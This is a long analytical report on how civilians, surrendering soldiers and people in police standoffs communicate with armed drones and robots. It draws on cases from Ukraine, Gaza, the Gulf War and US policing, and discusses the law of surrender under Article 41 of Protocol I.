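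| Kostiantynivka, January 2026 | Wrote in the snow | Ukrainian border guard | Dropped food |
| Lyman, spring 2026 | Walked; no signal on record | Ukrainian soldiers | Sent a ground robot with a written sign |
| Gaza City, June 2025 | Held a burial | Israeli forces, according to a mourner | Shot one man dead |
| Kruhliakivka, November 2025 | Carried a white flag | Russian forces, according to Ukraine | Killed two people |
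| Kherson, August 2026 | Held up garlic, pointed at vegetables | Russian forces, according to Ukraine | Chased and wounded him |
| Kostiantynivka, August 2026 | Carried flags marked "civilians" | Ukrainian forces, according to a resident | Killed one man |

These cases differ in too many ways to show how much signalling helps. In the successful cases, Ukrainian operators thought they were looking at fellow citizens, and most were using machines that could come back with a message. Yurii and the two people at Kruhliakivka faced FPV drones, which usually make only one trip. To isolate the effect of signalling, researchers would have to compare how the same operators treat people who signal and people who do not.

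### Children under quadcopters

Small children should not have to show that they are harmless. *Lethal Precision Without Accountability* (Syed, Bryant and colleagues, 2026), a paper for Brown University's Costs of War project, describes 18 children in Gaza with single gunshot wounds, all treated by Syed, an American emergency doctor, in August and September 2024. The people who brought them to hospital blamed quadcopters in 90% of the cases, and mostly said that the children had been walking or playing away from any fighting.

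The paper looks closely at five of the children. Mira Al-Dariny, aged four, was playing outside her family's tent when a bullet hit her in the head. She survived after brain surgery. A seven-year-old boy was playing in a street in a humanitarian zone when a bullet lodged in his neck. The shooter hit nobody else nearby. Scans of these two children and a 14-year-old girl suggest that the bullets entered at 30 to 60 degrees, a steeper angle than would normally result from a sniper firing at ground level. The bullets were 5.56 mm rounds, which Israeli forces commonly use, whereas Hamas's rifles take a different calibre.

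The calibre points to an Israeli weapon, but soldiers fire the same rounds from ordinary rifles, so it doesn't show that a drone fired the shots. The angle is better evidence, but a scan shows only the bullet's path through the body, and a level shot can leave a steep path in a child who is bending over. The case for quadcopters therefore depends heavily on the witnesses. Nizam Mamode, a British surgeon who worked at the same hospital in those months, told a parliamentary committee that children described a quadcopter coming down, hovering over them and shooting. His testimony appears in NPR's *Eyewitnesses in Gaza say Israel is using sniper drones to shoot Palestinians* (2024), which gathers accounts from more than a dozen people, including Syed, so the two reports are not fully independent.

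Israel has not confirmed that it uses quadcopters with guns. Its military told NPR that the claim of indiscriminate fire at children or other uninvolved civilians was "completely baseless". Both the accusation and the denial are hard to check because Israel keeps foreign journalists and investigators from working independently in Gaza. Quadcopters probably shot at least some of these children, though Syed and colleagues accept that the extent of such attacks is unclear. An operator who can use a drone's camera to aim a single bullet can usually see that a four-year-old is not a fighter, so if operators did aim at these children, no gesture would have saved them.

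### Machines that give orders

A drone operator with a loudspeaker can remove some of the guesswork by telling people how to show that they are complying. Israa Wael Abu Naji told the online magazine Meer that a quadcopter had flown through an empty window frame into her relatives' house. They kept still for fear that it would shoot, and it photographed them and left. Sometimes, she said, a voice from the quadcopter ordered people "don't move, raise your ID", and everyone in the house held up their identity cards.

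This testimony is weak on its own. Abu Naji was repeating what her relatives had told her, the interview was machine-translated, and the writer gave money to some Gazans who asked for help and requested stories in return. There is better evidence that quadcopters over Gaza carry loudspeakers. Anthony Aguilar, a retired US special forces officer who worked at aid sites there in 2025, told Syed and colleagues that Israeli forces fitted the same drones with a rifle, a rack of small bombs, a speaker or pepper spray, depending on the task. People below may not be able to tell which of these a drone is carrying, even if they have only seen that model used to give orders.

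Orders to leave are harder to obey safely than orders to keep still. Reem, a 37-year-old from Gaza City, said that quadcopters broadcast evacuation messages above her neighbourhood in March 2025, and that she saw them drop explosives on tents to burn them. She waited until nightfall to leave. Her account appears in *Like a video game* (Abraham, 2025), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. On some days during a mass evacuation near Khan Younis in August 2024, at least seven children reached the hospital within a few hours with single gunshot wounds to the head, according to Syed and colleagues.

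None of these accounts mentions a way to reply to the drone. Someone who missed half the message or cannot walk has no way to tell the operator, who may mistake them for someone who has chosen to disobey.

### Recorded cries

Loudspeakers also feature in a disputed claim that Israeli quadcopters played recordings of crying babies and screaming women in the Nuseirat refugee camp to draw people outside, then shot at them. The deaths and recordings that Gazans described online are part of this dispute. The claim's main source is Middle East Eye's *Israeli drones lure Palestinians with crying children recordings then shoot them* (April 2024). Samira Abu al-Leil, a resident, said that quadcopters opened fire during the recordings and shortly afterwards.

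The fact-checking site Snopes (2024) could neither confirm nor rule out the claim. It found a single video and few named witnesses, although the journalist who broke the story said she had interviewed at least five people and met others who refused to go on record. Snopes also pointed out that enemies have long accused each other of using babies' cries as bait. In the months that followed, five people gave Meer similar accounts, but none supplied a recording when asked. The Israeli military did not reply to Snopes and told another journalist that it does not comment on "operational tools".

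The recordings are plausible because the technology is ordinary and several residents say they heard the sounds. Their purpose is less certain, because residents inferred it from the shooting, and operators could also have played the sounds to frighten people or keep them awake.

The belief affects how people act whether or not the claim is true. Muhammed Abu Youssef, a 19-year-old in the camp, heard babies crying at about two in the morning and stayed indoors because people online had warned that the cries were fake. Anyone in real trouble outside that night would have had no way to convince him.

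Israeli soldiers faced the same doubt in December 2023, when their commanders believed that Hamas was playing recordings of weeping and of people speaking Hebrew. On 14 December an army drone detected signs reading "SOS" and "help, three hostages" on a building in Gaza. The next day nearby soldiers shot dead three Israeli hostages, one of whom was carrying a white flag. Some analysts suggested that fear of traps contributed to the shooting, according to a Washington Post report that Snopes cites.

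The army's inquiry, which L'Orient Today reported, found that commanders ordered their men to stop shooting at the last hostage and called him forward. Two soldiers did not hear the order over the noise of a tank, and killed him. An instruction to come forward protects a person only if everyone nearby with a weapon knows about it.

### Where presence counts as hostile

A signal gives an operator a reason to treat one person differently from another, unless the operator's rule is to attack anyone inside a set boundary. In that case, the decision depends only on where people are.

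The Russian Telegram channels that mapped Kherson's "red zones" stated this rule openly. In July 2024 one wrote that "any movement is a target" there, which would include a civilian waving at a drone. In December a channel posted video of an attack on three civilians repairing a roof, with the comment "Everything that moves will be destroyed". One map showed a zone of about 45.5 square kilometres, but the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine found that attacks reached well beyond it. Truth Hounds describes the zone as a strip about 2.5 kilometres deep along the Dnipro. UN News (2025) reported that by October 2025 UN investigators had found the same kind of attack along more than 300 kilometres of the river.

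Kherson residents could look at a map, but seven soldiers and officers told +972 Magazine that the army had closed parts of Gaza without marking the boundary. They said troops manually flew cheap commercial drones and dropped grenades on people who entered these areas. Y., who served in Rafah, said that troops drop a grenade on the first person who approaches, one or two more come and die, and "the rest understand". Two of the seven used versions of the phrase "learning through blood" to describe how residents were supposed to discover the boundary.

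Another soldier from Rafah, S., said that drones killed an average of one person a day in his battalion's area, that nearly all of them were unarmed, and that the troops never fired warning shots. The battalion's daily reports listed all the Palestinians killed as terrorists.

These soldiers did watch how people behaved, but mainly for grounds to suspect them. S. said his battalion suspected anyone who walked too fast of fleeing, and anyone who walked too slowly of knowing that soldiers were watching and trying to look normal. Bending down could count as "messing with the ground", a phrase the army first used for militants launching rockets. S. once saw people step about 20 metres into a closed area to collect clothes from the rubble of a house. He said the troops shot them even though anyone could see what they were doing.

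The seven anonymous soldiers were describing their own units and cannot speak for the whole army. +972 Magazine also saw daily reports that recorded dozens of drone strikes by S.'s battalion, and residents of Khan Younis separately described drones attacking people who went back to check on their homes. The Israeli military denied intentionally harming uninvolved people and said its orders explicitly prohibit shooting at them. Such orders protect few people if soldiers assume that everyone inside the line is involved. An officer told an Israeli journalist in July 2025 that anyone still in three districts of Gaza City after an evacuation order could no longer count as an uninvolved civilian.

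The ceasefire of October 2025 created a visible boundary, the Yellow Line, originally marked with yellow blocks. Hijazi and Nassar report that the line has since moved, that nobody tells residents when it does, and that quadcopters are the main means of enforcing it. According to the UN's humanitarian office, restrictions under the Yellow Line and a further "Orange Line" covered 64.9% of Gaza by June 2026, up from about 53%. A family can therefore go to sleep outside the restricted area and wake up inside it, having done nothing that they could explain with a signal.

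### Who records these encounters

Ukrainian forces supplied the footage or the account of all five encounters that went well. Border guards released the video of Krupich and the photograph of the message in the snow, soldiers described the bridge crossing, and the 3rd Army Corps filmed its robot with Horuzha. An army at war has reason to publish a video of its pilots feeding a hungry woman, but not one of a pilot ignoring her.

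Failed attempts to signal harmlessness leave less evidence than successful ones. According to a police spokesman quoted in the Kyiv Independent's *It started flying right at me* (2026), attacks like the one on Yurii happen daily in Kherson, but cameras catch few of them in such detail. Yurii also survived to explain what he was doing with the garlic. If he had died, the video would show a man running around a truck, and nobody could be sure that he had tried to signal.

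Attackers publish plenty of video, but they add their own descriptions of the victims. *Russian drone pilot had 15 seconds* (Bellini, 2026) reports that Russian military channels celebrated one FPV strike in eastern Ukraine as the "elimination" of enemy forces until independent monitors realised that the target was a young civilian.

Uneven reporting could make signalling to a drone look much more effective than it is, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that 100 civilians signal to a drone, and operators spare 20 of them and attack 80. If armed forces publish half of the cases in which they spared someone, and one in 40 of the attacks becomes public with the signal visible, the public record will contain ten successes and two failures. A reader would estimate the success rate at 83%, when it was really 20%.

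The record may also miss cases where a signal worked. A Russian or Israeli operator who sees a raised hand and turns the drone away has little reason to post the video, and the person below cannot know why it left. Nobody knows how often this happens. UN investigators hold hundreds of videos of attacks in Kherson region, and researchers could start by counting how many of the victims tried to signal before the drone struck.

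## Can a soldier surrender to a drone or a robot?

Russian soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian drones since 2022, and a few have surrendered to armed ground robots. With one disputed exception, operators steered these machines from a distance.

Surrenders to drones and robots are the best-documented exchanges of signals between people and armed machines. Soldiers have a gesture that armies already recognise and a treaty that protects anyone who makes it, whereas civilians in Kherson have to improvise with garlic. Ukraine has also published instructions for surrendering to a drone. Its forces have a practical reason to take and film prisoners, because Ukraine exchanges them for captured Ukrainians. According to Charter97 (2026), defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov wrote in March 2026 that each prisoner is a chance to bring a defender home. The evidence is detailed as a result, but it consists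 mostly of successful surrenders that one side chose to publish.

### The "I Want to Live" procedure

In late November 2022, Ukraine released footage of a Russian soldier throwing down his weapon, raising his hands and nervously following a drone to troops of the 54th Mechanized Brigade. A Ukrainian spokesman said in an article carried by the Deccan Herald that the surrender was unplanned, and that its success made the military think it could do the same again. Within weeks, the General Staff published a Russian-language video explaining how to surrender to a drone. The video became part of "I Want to Live", a government project that had been taking surrender requests since September.

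Balachuk (2022), in *Russian soldiers may surrender to Ukrainian drones*, and Schneier (2022), in *How to Surrender to a Drone*, describe the steps in the video:

1. The soldier contacts the project through Telegram. Once staff have verified him, they send him to a particular place at a particular time.
2. He arrives punctually, because a quadcopter cannot stay in the air for long, and waits for it to appear.
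3. He looks at the drone and raises his hands to the sides and up, which means that he is ready to follow commands.
4. The operator moves the drone up and down a few metres to acknowledge him.
5. The drone flies at walking pace towards Ukrainian troops, and he follows it.
6. If the battery runs low, the operator flies the drone back to base. The soldier stays where he is and greets the next drone in the same way.

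The drone's up-and-down movement gives the soldier a reply, which most civilians under drones never get. It shows him that the operator has seen his raised hands and understood them. Without it, he could not tell whether the drone was about to lead him away or drop a grenade.

Prior contact does even more to prevent mistakes. The operator expects a man at that spot and has less reason to suspect an ambush. The soldier expects a drone, so when he sees one hovering he understands that his escort has arrived, though most people could infer very little from it. When he raises his hands, he only has to confirm what both sides already believe.

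Operators have since found other ways to communicate. A Ukrainian scout told Kyiv Post that the operator of a Mavic, a common quadcopter, can nod its camera for "yes" or shake it for "no", and sometimes drops a note promising food and safety. According to the drone news site DroneXL (2026), by August 2024 Ukraine was also using drones with loudspeakers and microphones to arrange surrenders.

Far more people ask about surrendering than go through with it. In *How Russian Soldiers Can Surrender and Actually Survive*, the project's spokesperson, Matviienko, reported more than 47,000 applications and more than 400 surrenders by mid-2025, or fewer than one surrender per 100 applications. Some callers only wanted to know how to surrender if they ever had to. DroneXL reported more than 4,000 surrenders through drone guidance, but it probably mistook requests for surrenders, since the project had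 already counted 4,300 requests by December 2022.

Matviienko also writes that every evacuation attempt has succeeded. That claim depends on what counts as an attempt, because a soldier who died on his way to the meeting point might not appear in the figures. The figure of 400 also excludes soldiers who surrendered to a drone without contacting the project, and may include some who never encountered a drone.

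### What counts as surrender

Article 41 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which binds both Russia and Ukraine, forbids attacks on anyone who is hors de combat, or out of the fight. That includes anyone who is in the enemy's power, is too wounded or sick to defend themselves, or "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". A person loses this protection by committing a hostile act or trying to escape. Killing a soldier who has surrendered is a war crime.

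The treaty does not prescribe a gesture of surrender. The usual one is to lay down weapons and raise both hands, according to *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* (Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute, 2023), a guide for soldiers. Someone taken by surprise may raise their arms while still carrying a weapon.

A white flag is ambiguous because it traditionally means a wish to negotiate rather than to surrender. At Goose Green, during the Falklands War, a British lieutenant and two soldiers went forward to accept what they thought was a surrender, and enemy fire killed them. One group of Argentines had apparently raised the flag while another was still fighting.

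A surrendering soldier must genuinely intend to surrender and make that intention clear. The European Court of Human Rights applied this rule in 2008 to a Hungarian insurgent whom police shot in 1956. He had hidden a handgun, which he drew after arguing with an officer. The court held that a person must at least raise his hands to surrender, and that the insurgent had not clearly done so. A drone operator can see raised hands easily enough, but not a pistol inside a coat.

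Contacting the hotline does not protect a soldier from attack. David Wallace and Shane Reeves, two generals who have taught at the US military academy at West Point, argue in *The "I Want to Live" Project and Technologically-Enabled Surrender* (Articles of War, 2023) that a soldier who calls and then goes back to his unit is still a lawful target. In their view, he clearly expresses an intention to surrender only when he meets the drone, puts down his weapon and follows it. He therefore has no legal protection on the way to the meeting point, even though he is following Ukraine's instructions. The unit that sent the drone has reason to spare him, but another Ukrainian unit may see only a Russian soldier walking towards its position.

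### The dispute over aircraft

The US Department of Defense's law of war manual also requires that accepting the surrender be feasible for the other side. In its example, a crew fires an anti-aircraft gun at one plane, then raises its hands seconds before a second plane attacks. The second plane cannot land to take the crew prisoner, so under the manual their surrender does not protect them.

On the strictest legal reading, nobody can surrender to an aircraft, because its crew cannot take anyone into custody. An American Apache helicopter crew followed that reading in Iraq. After the crew attacked a truck carrying two insurgents, the men came out and signalled that they wanted to surrender. The crew understood the signal and radioed headquarters, which passed on a military lawyer's advice that the men "cannot surrender to aircraft and are still valid targets". The crew opened fire again and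 eventually killed both men.

The legal scholar Adam Roberts called the advice "dogmatic and wrong". Most lawyers who have written on the question think the answer depends on the circumstances, such as whether the crew can see the signal and whether troops can reach the people surrendering. The advice also contradicts earlier American practice. Wallace and Reeves note that Iraqi soldiers surrendered to Apache and Kiowa helicopters in 1991.

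Jasutis and colleagues object to the feasibility condition because Article 41 does not contain one. They also think the manual's phrase "offer of surrender" wrongly suggests that the soldier receiving the offer is free to refuse it. But their own test for an effective surrender includes whether the other side could reasonably be expected to notice it and respond.

These positions are compatible if feasibility means being able to notice the signal and stop the attack, whether or not the attacker can take prisoners. The wording of Article 41 supports this reading because it lists being in the enemy's power and expressing an intention to surrender as separate grounds for protection, and the second would add very little if it also required custody. A Harvard manual on air warfare that Jasutis and colleagues quote similarly requires a unit that cannot escort its prisoners to release them unharmed.

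The objection to this reading is that a man who raises his hands to a helicopter may pick up his rifle once it has gone. That risk is real, but the law already requires ground troops to accept it. Jasutis and colleagues conclude that a platoon that needs its guards back in the fight must leave its prisoners unharmed, even though the prisoners may rejoin the enemy.

William Biggerstaff and Caitlin Chiaramonte, US military law teachers, argue that a drone can sometimes do more than a helicopter to accept a surrender. In Articles of War's *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (2023), they compare Ukraine's quadcopters to a single infantryman sent out to meet a group of Russians and bring them back. The operator can confirm that a man has his hands up, acknowledge him and lead him to a collection point. They think this gives the operator enough control for the surrender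 to take effect when the soldier starts to obey, rather than when he reaches Ukrainian troops.

They add that the drone does not have to be armed. If twenty soldiers can surrender to an unarmed medic who could not stop them from running away, they can also surrender to an unarmed quadcopter, which may not be able to stop them either.

If they are right, the soldier becomes a prisoner of war as soon as he submits to the drone, and Ukraine must protect, feed and care for him from then on.

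Their argument fits a planned meeting with a quadcopter much better than an attack by an FPV drone, whose pilot may have only seconds to react and usually cannot escort anyone. The FPV pilot is in a similar position to the second plane in the American manual. But while the video link works, the pilot can often stop the attack even without being able to take a prisoner. It is a separate question whether a weapon with no operator watching could also stop its attack.

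### From the Gulf War to Ukraine

Accounts of the first surrender to a drone differ on important details. During the 1991 Gulf War, American battleships used the Pioneer, a small propeller-driven drone, to find targets for their guns. According to the U.S. Navy's *RQ-2A Pioneer Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV)* (2020), the USS Wisconsin flew one low over Faylaka Island, off Kuwait, shortly after heavy shelling. The Iraqis there recognised its engine noise, expected more shells, and waved handkerchiefs, undershirts and bedsheets. The drone's crew asked the ship's captain what to do with them.

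A naval chronology reproduced in HistoryCentral's *United States Naval Aviation* says that 40 Iraqis surrendered to a drone from the battleship USS Wisconsin on 27 February, "thinking it was manned". A Navy report on GulfLINK, a US government archive, describes hundreds of soldiers with white flags and credits the drone of another battleship, the USS Missouri. William Arkin says in *Drone of the Day* that his book on drone warfare, *Unmanned*, completely debunks the story of soldiers surrendering to a drone with handkerchiefs and bedsheets.

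The contradictions are good reason to doubt the more colourful details, but some attempt to surrender to a drone probably did happen. The Los Angeles Times' *The Gulf War*, a report from the time, quotes an American officer telling reporters that armed Iraqi soldiers had tried to do so. If the chronology is right, though, the Iraqis thought they were signalling to a pilot in the aircraft. They may also have waited a long time to be collected, because helicopters with loudspeakers did not round up the surrendering troops on Faylaka until 3 March.

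In Ukraine, soldiers usually know that the aircraft above them has no pilot on board. Some have surrendered to one without arranging it beforehand. A video that Kyiv Post could not verify shows a Russian soldier throwing pieces of metal at an FPV drone from Ukraine's 79th Brigade before raising his hands and walking towards Ukrainian positions. According to Charter97, a large quadcopter broadcast an order over a loudspeaker in March 2026 for Russian paratroopers to raise their hands and follow it, and four did.

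Ground robots were first involved in a surrender in July 2025, when Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade attacked a Russian position in Kharkiv region with FPV drones and ground robots carrying explosives. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender* (2025) reports that the surviving Russians announced their surrender as another robot approached the wrecked dugout. Aerial drones then led them to Ukrainian lines (Defense One, 2026). Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots* adds that infantry moved in only after the surrender.

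The clearest case of surrender to a ground robot happened near Lyman in January 2026. Video from the manufacturer, DevDroid, shows three Russian soldiers, one at a time, approaching a tracked robot armed with a machine gun, taking off their gear and lying down beside it. Euromaidan Press' *For first time in history, Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian* calls the robot autonomous. Particle News' *New video shows Russian soldiers surrendering to Ukrainian gun mounted ground robot*, a summary of other outlets' reports, describes it as remotely operated, with a drone watching from above. Remote operation is much more likely, because the robot's gun is remotely operated and being able to detect targets does not mean the robot can accept a surrender.

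### To the machine or to the troops?

Reports often say soldiers surrendered to a robot when they actually surrendered to people. Euromaidan Press' *Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot* (2026) quotes a training officer from Ukraine's 131st Reconnaissance Battalion, who said that Russian soldiers heard a machine gun nearby and gave up without realising that a robot was firing it.

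A platoon commander from the same battalion later gave 24 Kanal a fuller account of what was probably the same operation, in winter 2026. A Ukrainian reconnaissance group was searching a village when Russian soldiers fatally wounded one of its members. The group pulled back, and bomber drones, FPV drones and the robot attacked for five to seven minutes. The Russians then shouted that they wanted to surrender, and the Ukrainians took four or five prisoners. The robot helped to force the surrender, but the Russians were shouting to troops who were close enough to talk to them.

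The same is true of the largest case, Operation Vivaldi. *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026), published by CNN in October, reports Ukraine's claim that it captured more than 250 Russians in the offensive. During one assault, Ukrainian forces dropped ground robots with heavy guns more than ten kilometres behind Russian lines and controlled them from distant command centres. CNN could not verify the claims, but the Ukrainian video shows soldiers closely guarding the prisoners.

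Robots were only part of the reason these men surrendered. In NV's *Over 250 Russian troops captured after units surrounded without food or water* (2026), a Ukrainian commander said that their units were surrounded and starving, and that whole groups came out in an organised way with their officers. Officers who lead their men out to enemy infantry are not relying on a robot to understand that they are surrendering.

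| When and where | Machine | What the soldiers did | To whom they surrendered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait, February 1991 | Pioneer drone | Waved cloth, according to the Navy | The drone's crew, though they may have thought a pilot was on board |
| Kharkiv region, July 2025 | FPV drones and ground robots carrying explosives | Announced surrender, then followed drones | The operators; infantry arrived later |
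| Near Lyman, January 2026 | Ground robot with a machine gun | Took off their gear and lay down | Most likely the operator |
| Village searched by the 131st Battalion, winter 2026 | Ground robot with a machine gun, and drones | Shouted | Troops nearby |
| Video published in March 2026 | Quadcopter with a loudspeaker | Followed its orders | The operators, then troops |
| Operation Vivaldi, autumn 2026 | Ground robots and drones, among other weapons | Came out with their officers | Apparently troops |

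### What goes wrong

A soldier without instructions may mistake a message for an attack. In a video described in FUNKER530's *Drone Drops Instructions For Surrender To Russian Soldier*, a lone Russian sees something fall from a drone and runs behind a destroyed tank. When it doesn't explode, he picks it up, throws it away in case it has a delayed fuse, then picks it up again. It is a note with instructions to follow the drone if he wants to live. He nods to the drone and follows it.

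Official advice for soldiers who can't contact the I Want to Live project beforehand is not much use with a drone. The project's *About the project* tells them to drop their weapon, raise their hands, hold a white cloth if possible, shout "I surrender" in Ukrainian, and then approach when Ukrainian soldiers tell them to. This works if a Ukrainian soldier is within earshot. A drone's operator cannot hear the shout unless the drone has a microphone, and the soldier has to work out what the drone's movements mean unless it has a loudspeaker.

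Even after a successful exchange with the drone, the soldier may have to wait or walk a long way before anyone takes custody of him. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte ask whether Ukraine would have to drop food and shelter to prisoners who could not move, send medics to wounded ones, and warn other units not to shoot at them. If the drone leaves to recharge, he has no weapon or escort, and the next drone to find him may be Russian.

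Custody is even harder when many soldiers surrender. Articles of War's *Surrender as a Weapon* (2026) reports that tens of thousands of Iraqi soldiers surrendered in 1991, and that holding them drew American-led forces away from the fighting. Under the American manual, however, the inconvenience of guarding prisoners does not justify refusing a surrender.

A soldier's own side may attack him as he surrenders. The Ukrainian commander in NV said that Russian forces try to kill soldiers whom they see surrendering, and that he would otherwise have had more prisoners. Matviienko writes that many such cases have been documented. 24 Kanal reported that prisoners from Operation Vivaldi also described shootings by their own command. All these accounts come from Ukrainian officials or men in Ukrainian captivity, so they are a poor guide to how often this happens, but the danger is easy to believe because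 Russian drones can see a surrender signal as clearly as Ukrainian drones can.

"I Want to Live" tries to hide as much of the surrender as possible. The soldier makes his arrangements in private, and Ukraine records him as captured in combat so that his family keeps its state payments. But he still has to walk behind a drone towards enemy lines, with nothing in the procedure to hide him.

### Feigned surrender

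Pretending to surrender in order to kill is a form of perfidy, the betrayal of an enemy's trust in the protections of the law of war, and can be a war crime. It also makes later surrenders more dangerous. Jasutis and colleagues describe ambushes in 2003 in which Iraqis pretended to surrender and then killed US Marines who approached them. American troops became much more likely to shoot Iraqis who did anything unexpected while surrendering. In 2001, the head of Sri Lanka's army said that Tamil Tiger rebels hid suicide bombers among people surrendering, and that few of his soldiers would risk taking prisoners.

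A drone removes some of this danger because the operator risks only a machine. A soldier facing a man who walks towards him with one hand in his pocket may have a second to decide whether to fire, while a quadcopter operator can back the drone away and look again. A loudspeaker also lets the operator give an order and see whether the man obeys. The three Russians near Lyman took off their gear beside a robot, so a hidden grenade would have destroyed equipment but probably killed no Ukrainians.

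The danger returns when somebody has to search the prisoner, but clear instructions can reduce it. Jasutis and colleagues imagine 40 unarmed men approaching a trench when 20 of them suddenly start to run. They may be attacking or fleeing their own side's fire. If the troops have told them to walk slowly, running is better evidence of a trick. Ukraine's procedure for surrendering to a drone sets a walking pace, which helps in the same way because a man who runs ahead of the drone is visibly not following the procedure.

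### Refused surrenders

The Apache killings are the best-documented refusal from the air, and they became public only because WikiLeaks published American military logs in 2010. It is less clear whether American tank crews refused surrenders in the 1991 war, when they used plough blades to fill in Iraqi trenches and buried soldiers who had tried to surrender. The tank crews may not have noticed the attempts, whereas the Apache crew reported one by radio. An official US report argued that a surrender has to reach the other side at a time when they can act on it, and that this is difficult during a hard battle.

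No one knows how often drone operators in Ukraine refuse a surrender. The project's figure of 400 counts only people who reached captivity, and failed surrenders, like civilians' failed signals, are less likely to become public. If footage of a refusal surfaced, investigators could check whether the man's hands were visible, how long the operator had to react, and whether the drone could still have turned away. They can seldom establish as much when a soldier fires a rifle from a trench.

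## How do people respond to police robots and police drones?

The Russians who lay down beside an armed robot near Lyman knew that it could kill them. People who meet a police robot seldom face that danger, and many people never notice a police drone overhead. Officers send ground robots into standoffs and fly drones to emergency calls, and a person almost always steers these machines. Officers also put patrol robots in public places, and some of these robots drive themselves around a set area while staff monitor them remotely.

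### Robots in a standoff

*A Broad View on Robot Self-Defense* (Cooney, Shiomi and colleagues, 2023) reports that most American SWAT teams, the police units that handle armed standoffs, have access to robots. The teams use them mainly to deal with explosives and to scout buildings. Officers can steer a robot into a building to see who is inside without risking being shot.

On 7 July 2016 a gunman, Micah Johnson, killed five police officers in Dallas and retreated into a college building. He told negotiators he had planted bombs. When the talks failed, officers attached about a pound of plastic explosive to the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, steered the robot close to him and set off the charge, which killed him. The police chief, David Brown, said any other option would have exposed officers to grave danger. A grand jury later declined to indict the officers involved.

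The robot kept officers at a distance, which supports both sides of the argument about Dallas. No officer had to charge a man who had already killed five people. But American police normally justify killing by an immediate threat to somebody's life, and officers behind cover with a robot in front of them can often wait. In Dallas, waiting would have been dangerous if Johnson really had planted bombs, so the case is a poor precedent for an ordinary siege.

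Johnson could not have known from the robot's appearance why it was coming. Police use the same kind of robot to bring a camera or a phone, and it rolls forward in much the same way whatever it carries.

San Francisco debated in advance whether its police could use robots to kill. A California law from 2021 requires police to get elected officials' approval for military-style equipment. In November 2022 the city's police proposed a policy that would let them kill with a robot when lives were in imminent danger and no other use of force would work as well. They had no plans to fit the robots with guns but wanted to be able to use explosives. The city's supervisors approved the policy by eight votes to three. A week later, after protests, they banned lethal use for the time being and sent the question back to a committee.

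The police still acquired other machines after the reversal. In 2024 the city's voters passed Measure E, which gave officers more freedom to use surveillance technology. KQED (2026) reported that police drones had already flown more in 2026 than in all of 2025.

Public opinion on robots that use force depends on what people imagine the robot doing. Cooney and colleagues asked people in Japan and the United States about a robot that uses force to protect someone from an attacker, and respondents broadly accepted the idea, with some differences between the two countries. The San Francisco protesters were objecting to a policy their own police could have used, rather than judging a description of a rescue.

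People in standoffs with police have reacted to robots in different ways. In Albuquerque in 2014, police used a robot to release a chemical irritant in a motel room where an armed man had barricaded himself, and he surrendered. In San Jose the next year, a robot brought a phone and a pizza to a man with a knife who was threatening to jump off a bridge, and police later took him into custody. In September 2016, Los Angeles County deputies distracted a man lying in the desert with a gun beside him while a robot took the gun. He surrendered when he noticed it was gone.

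None of these men had to work out what the robot was going to do. In San Jose, the phone mattered more than the robot because officers could use the phone to talk to the man without approaching him. The man in the desert did not notice the robot until it had finished its task.

In March 2024, state police in Barnstable, Massachusetts, sent Spot, a robot dog made by Boston Dynamics, into a house where a man with a rifle was hiding. According to the police, he knocked it over, but it righted itself and followed him up the stairs. He knocked it down again and shot it three times. The operator presumably wanted to keep him in view, but a robot that gets back up and follows someone upstairs looks as though it is attacking. The shooting is also the best argument for sending the robot, since an officer might otherwise have gone up the stairs first.

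These cases became news because they were unusual, and most of the accounts come from the police. Comparing standoffs with and without robots would give better evidence, but police tend to send robots to the most dangerous standoffs, which would make the robots look worse than they are.

### Patrol robots in public places

A person in a siege knows why the police are there, but someone who meets a patrol robot in a car park is given no explanation for it. For *Would I Feel More Secure With a Robot?* (2023), Marcu, Lin and colleagues interviewed 17 people in the United States in 2020 about what they would think of such a robot. None had knowingly met a security robot, so the researchers showed them photographs of an airport, a shopping mall, a grocery store, a playground and a residential street, edited to include a Knightscope K5, a wheeled robot about five feet (1.5 metres) tall with cameras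 and an intercom.

Most of the interviewees thought the robot was there to watch people and collect data, for instance to catch shoplifters or check faces at an airport. Some imagined that a security robot might carry a Taser or a gun, although the K5 is unarmed. They also drew conclusions about a place from the robot's presence. One woman said a robot in a car park would make her wonder, "did something happen here?" Another interviewee could see why a playground might have one by day, but thought it would probably be watching homeless people at night.

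Interviewees were much less sure who was watching through the robot. Some assumed it had an operator somewhere, while others wondered how much it acted on its own. They worried about mistakes if they imagined the robot in control, and about motives if they imagined a person. They also disagreed about whom to trust. One man preferred the government to private companies, which he thought answered only to paying clients. An interviewee from Tacoma, where Manuel Ellis had died in police custody, did not want local police or immigration agents to have such robots.

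People expected the robot to record them, call the police or tell a trespasser to leave. One man said he would avoid it, but might go to it for help if somebody was harassing him. Several women said they would feel safer with a robot than with a human guard, because a robot would not grope or assault them. "It doesn't have any intentions," one said. But an operator does, and can use the robot's camera to follow a woman across a car park.

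The participants gave opinions about a photograph, and none of them were Black. The interviews took place during the 2020 protests against police killings, which several participants mentioned.

Experiments that measure what people do in response to a robot are less common. Marcu and colleagues cite one in which half the participants followed a security robot's spoken instructions. In another, perceived aggressiveness had little effect on whether people obeyed a robot, but those who disobeyed felt less safe around it. Making a robot frightening may therefore do little to increase obedience.

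New York's police ended their contract for a robot dog, called Digidog, in April 2021. Marcu and colleagues attribute the decision to a backlash from people who feared that the robot would become a surveillance drone on the ground. Officers had taken it into a public housing building that month, which added to the anger. A new mayor, Eric Adams, brought the robot dog back in 2023, which reflected the change of mayor more than any change in public opinion.

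Adams also tried a K5 in the Times Square subway station for two months. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Attitudes Toward AI-powered Robots in Policing*, report that people repeatedly vandalised it, hardly anyone pressed its emergency button, and many worried about privacy. The vandalism and the rarely used button are evidence of how people behave around a real robot, which the interviews could not provide. The low use of the button is harder to interpret than the vandalism, because most passengers had no emergency to report.

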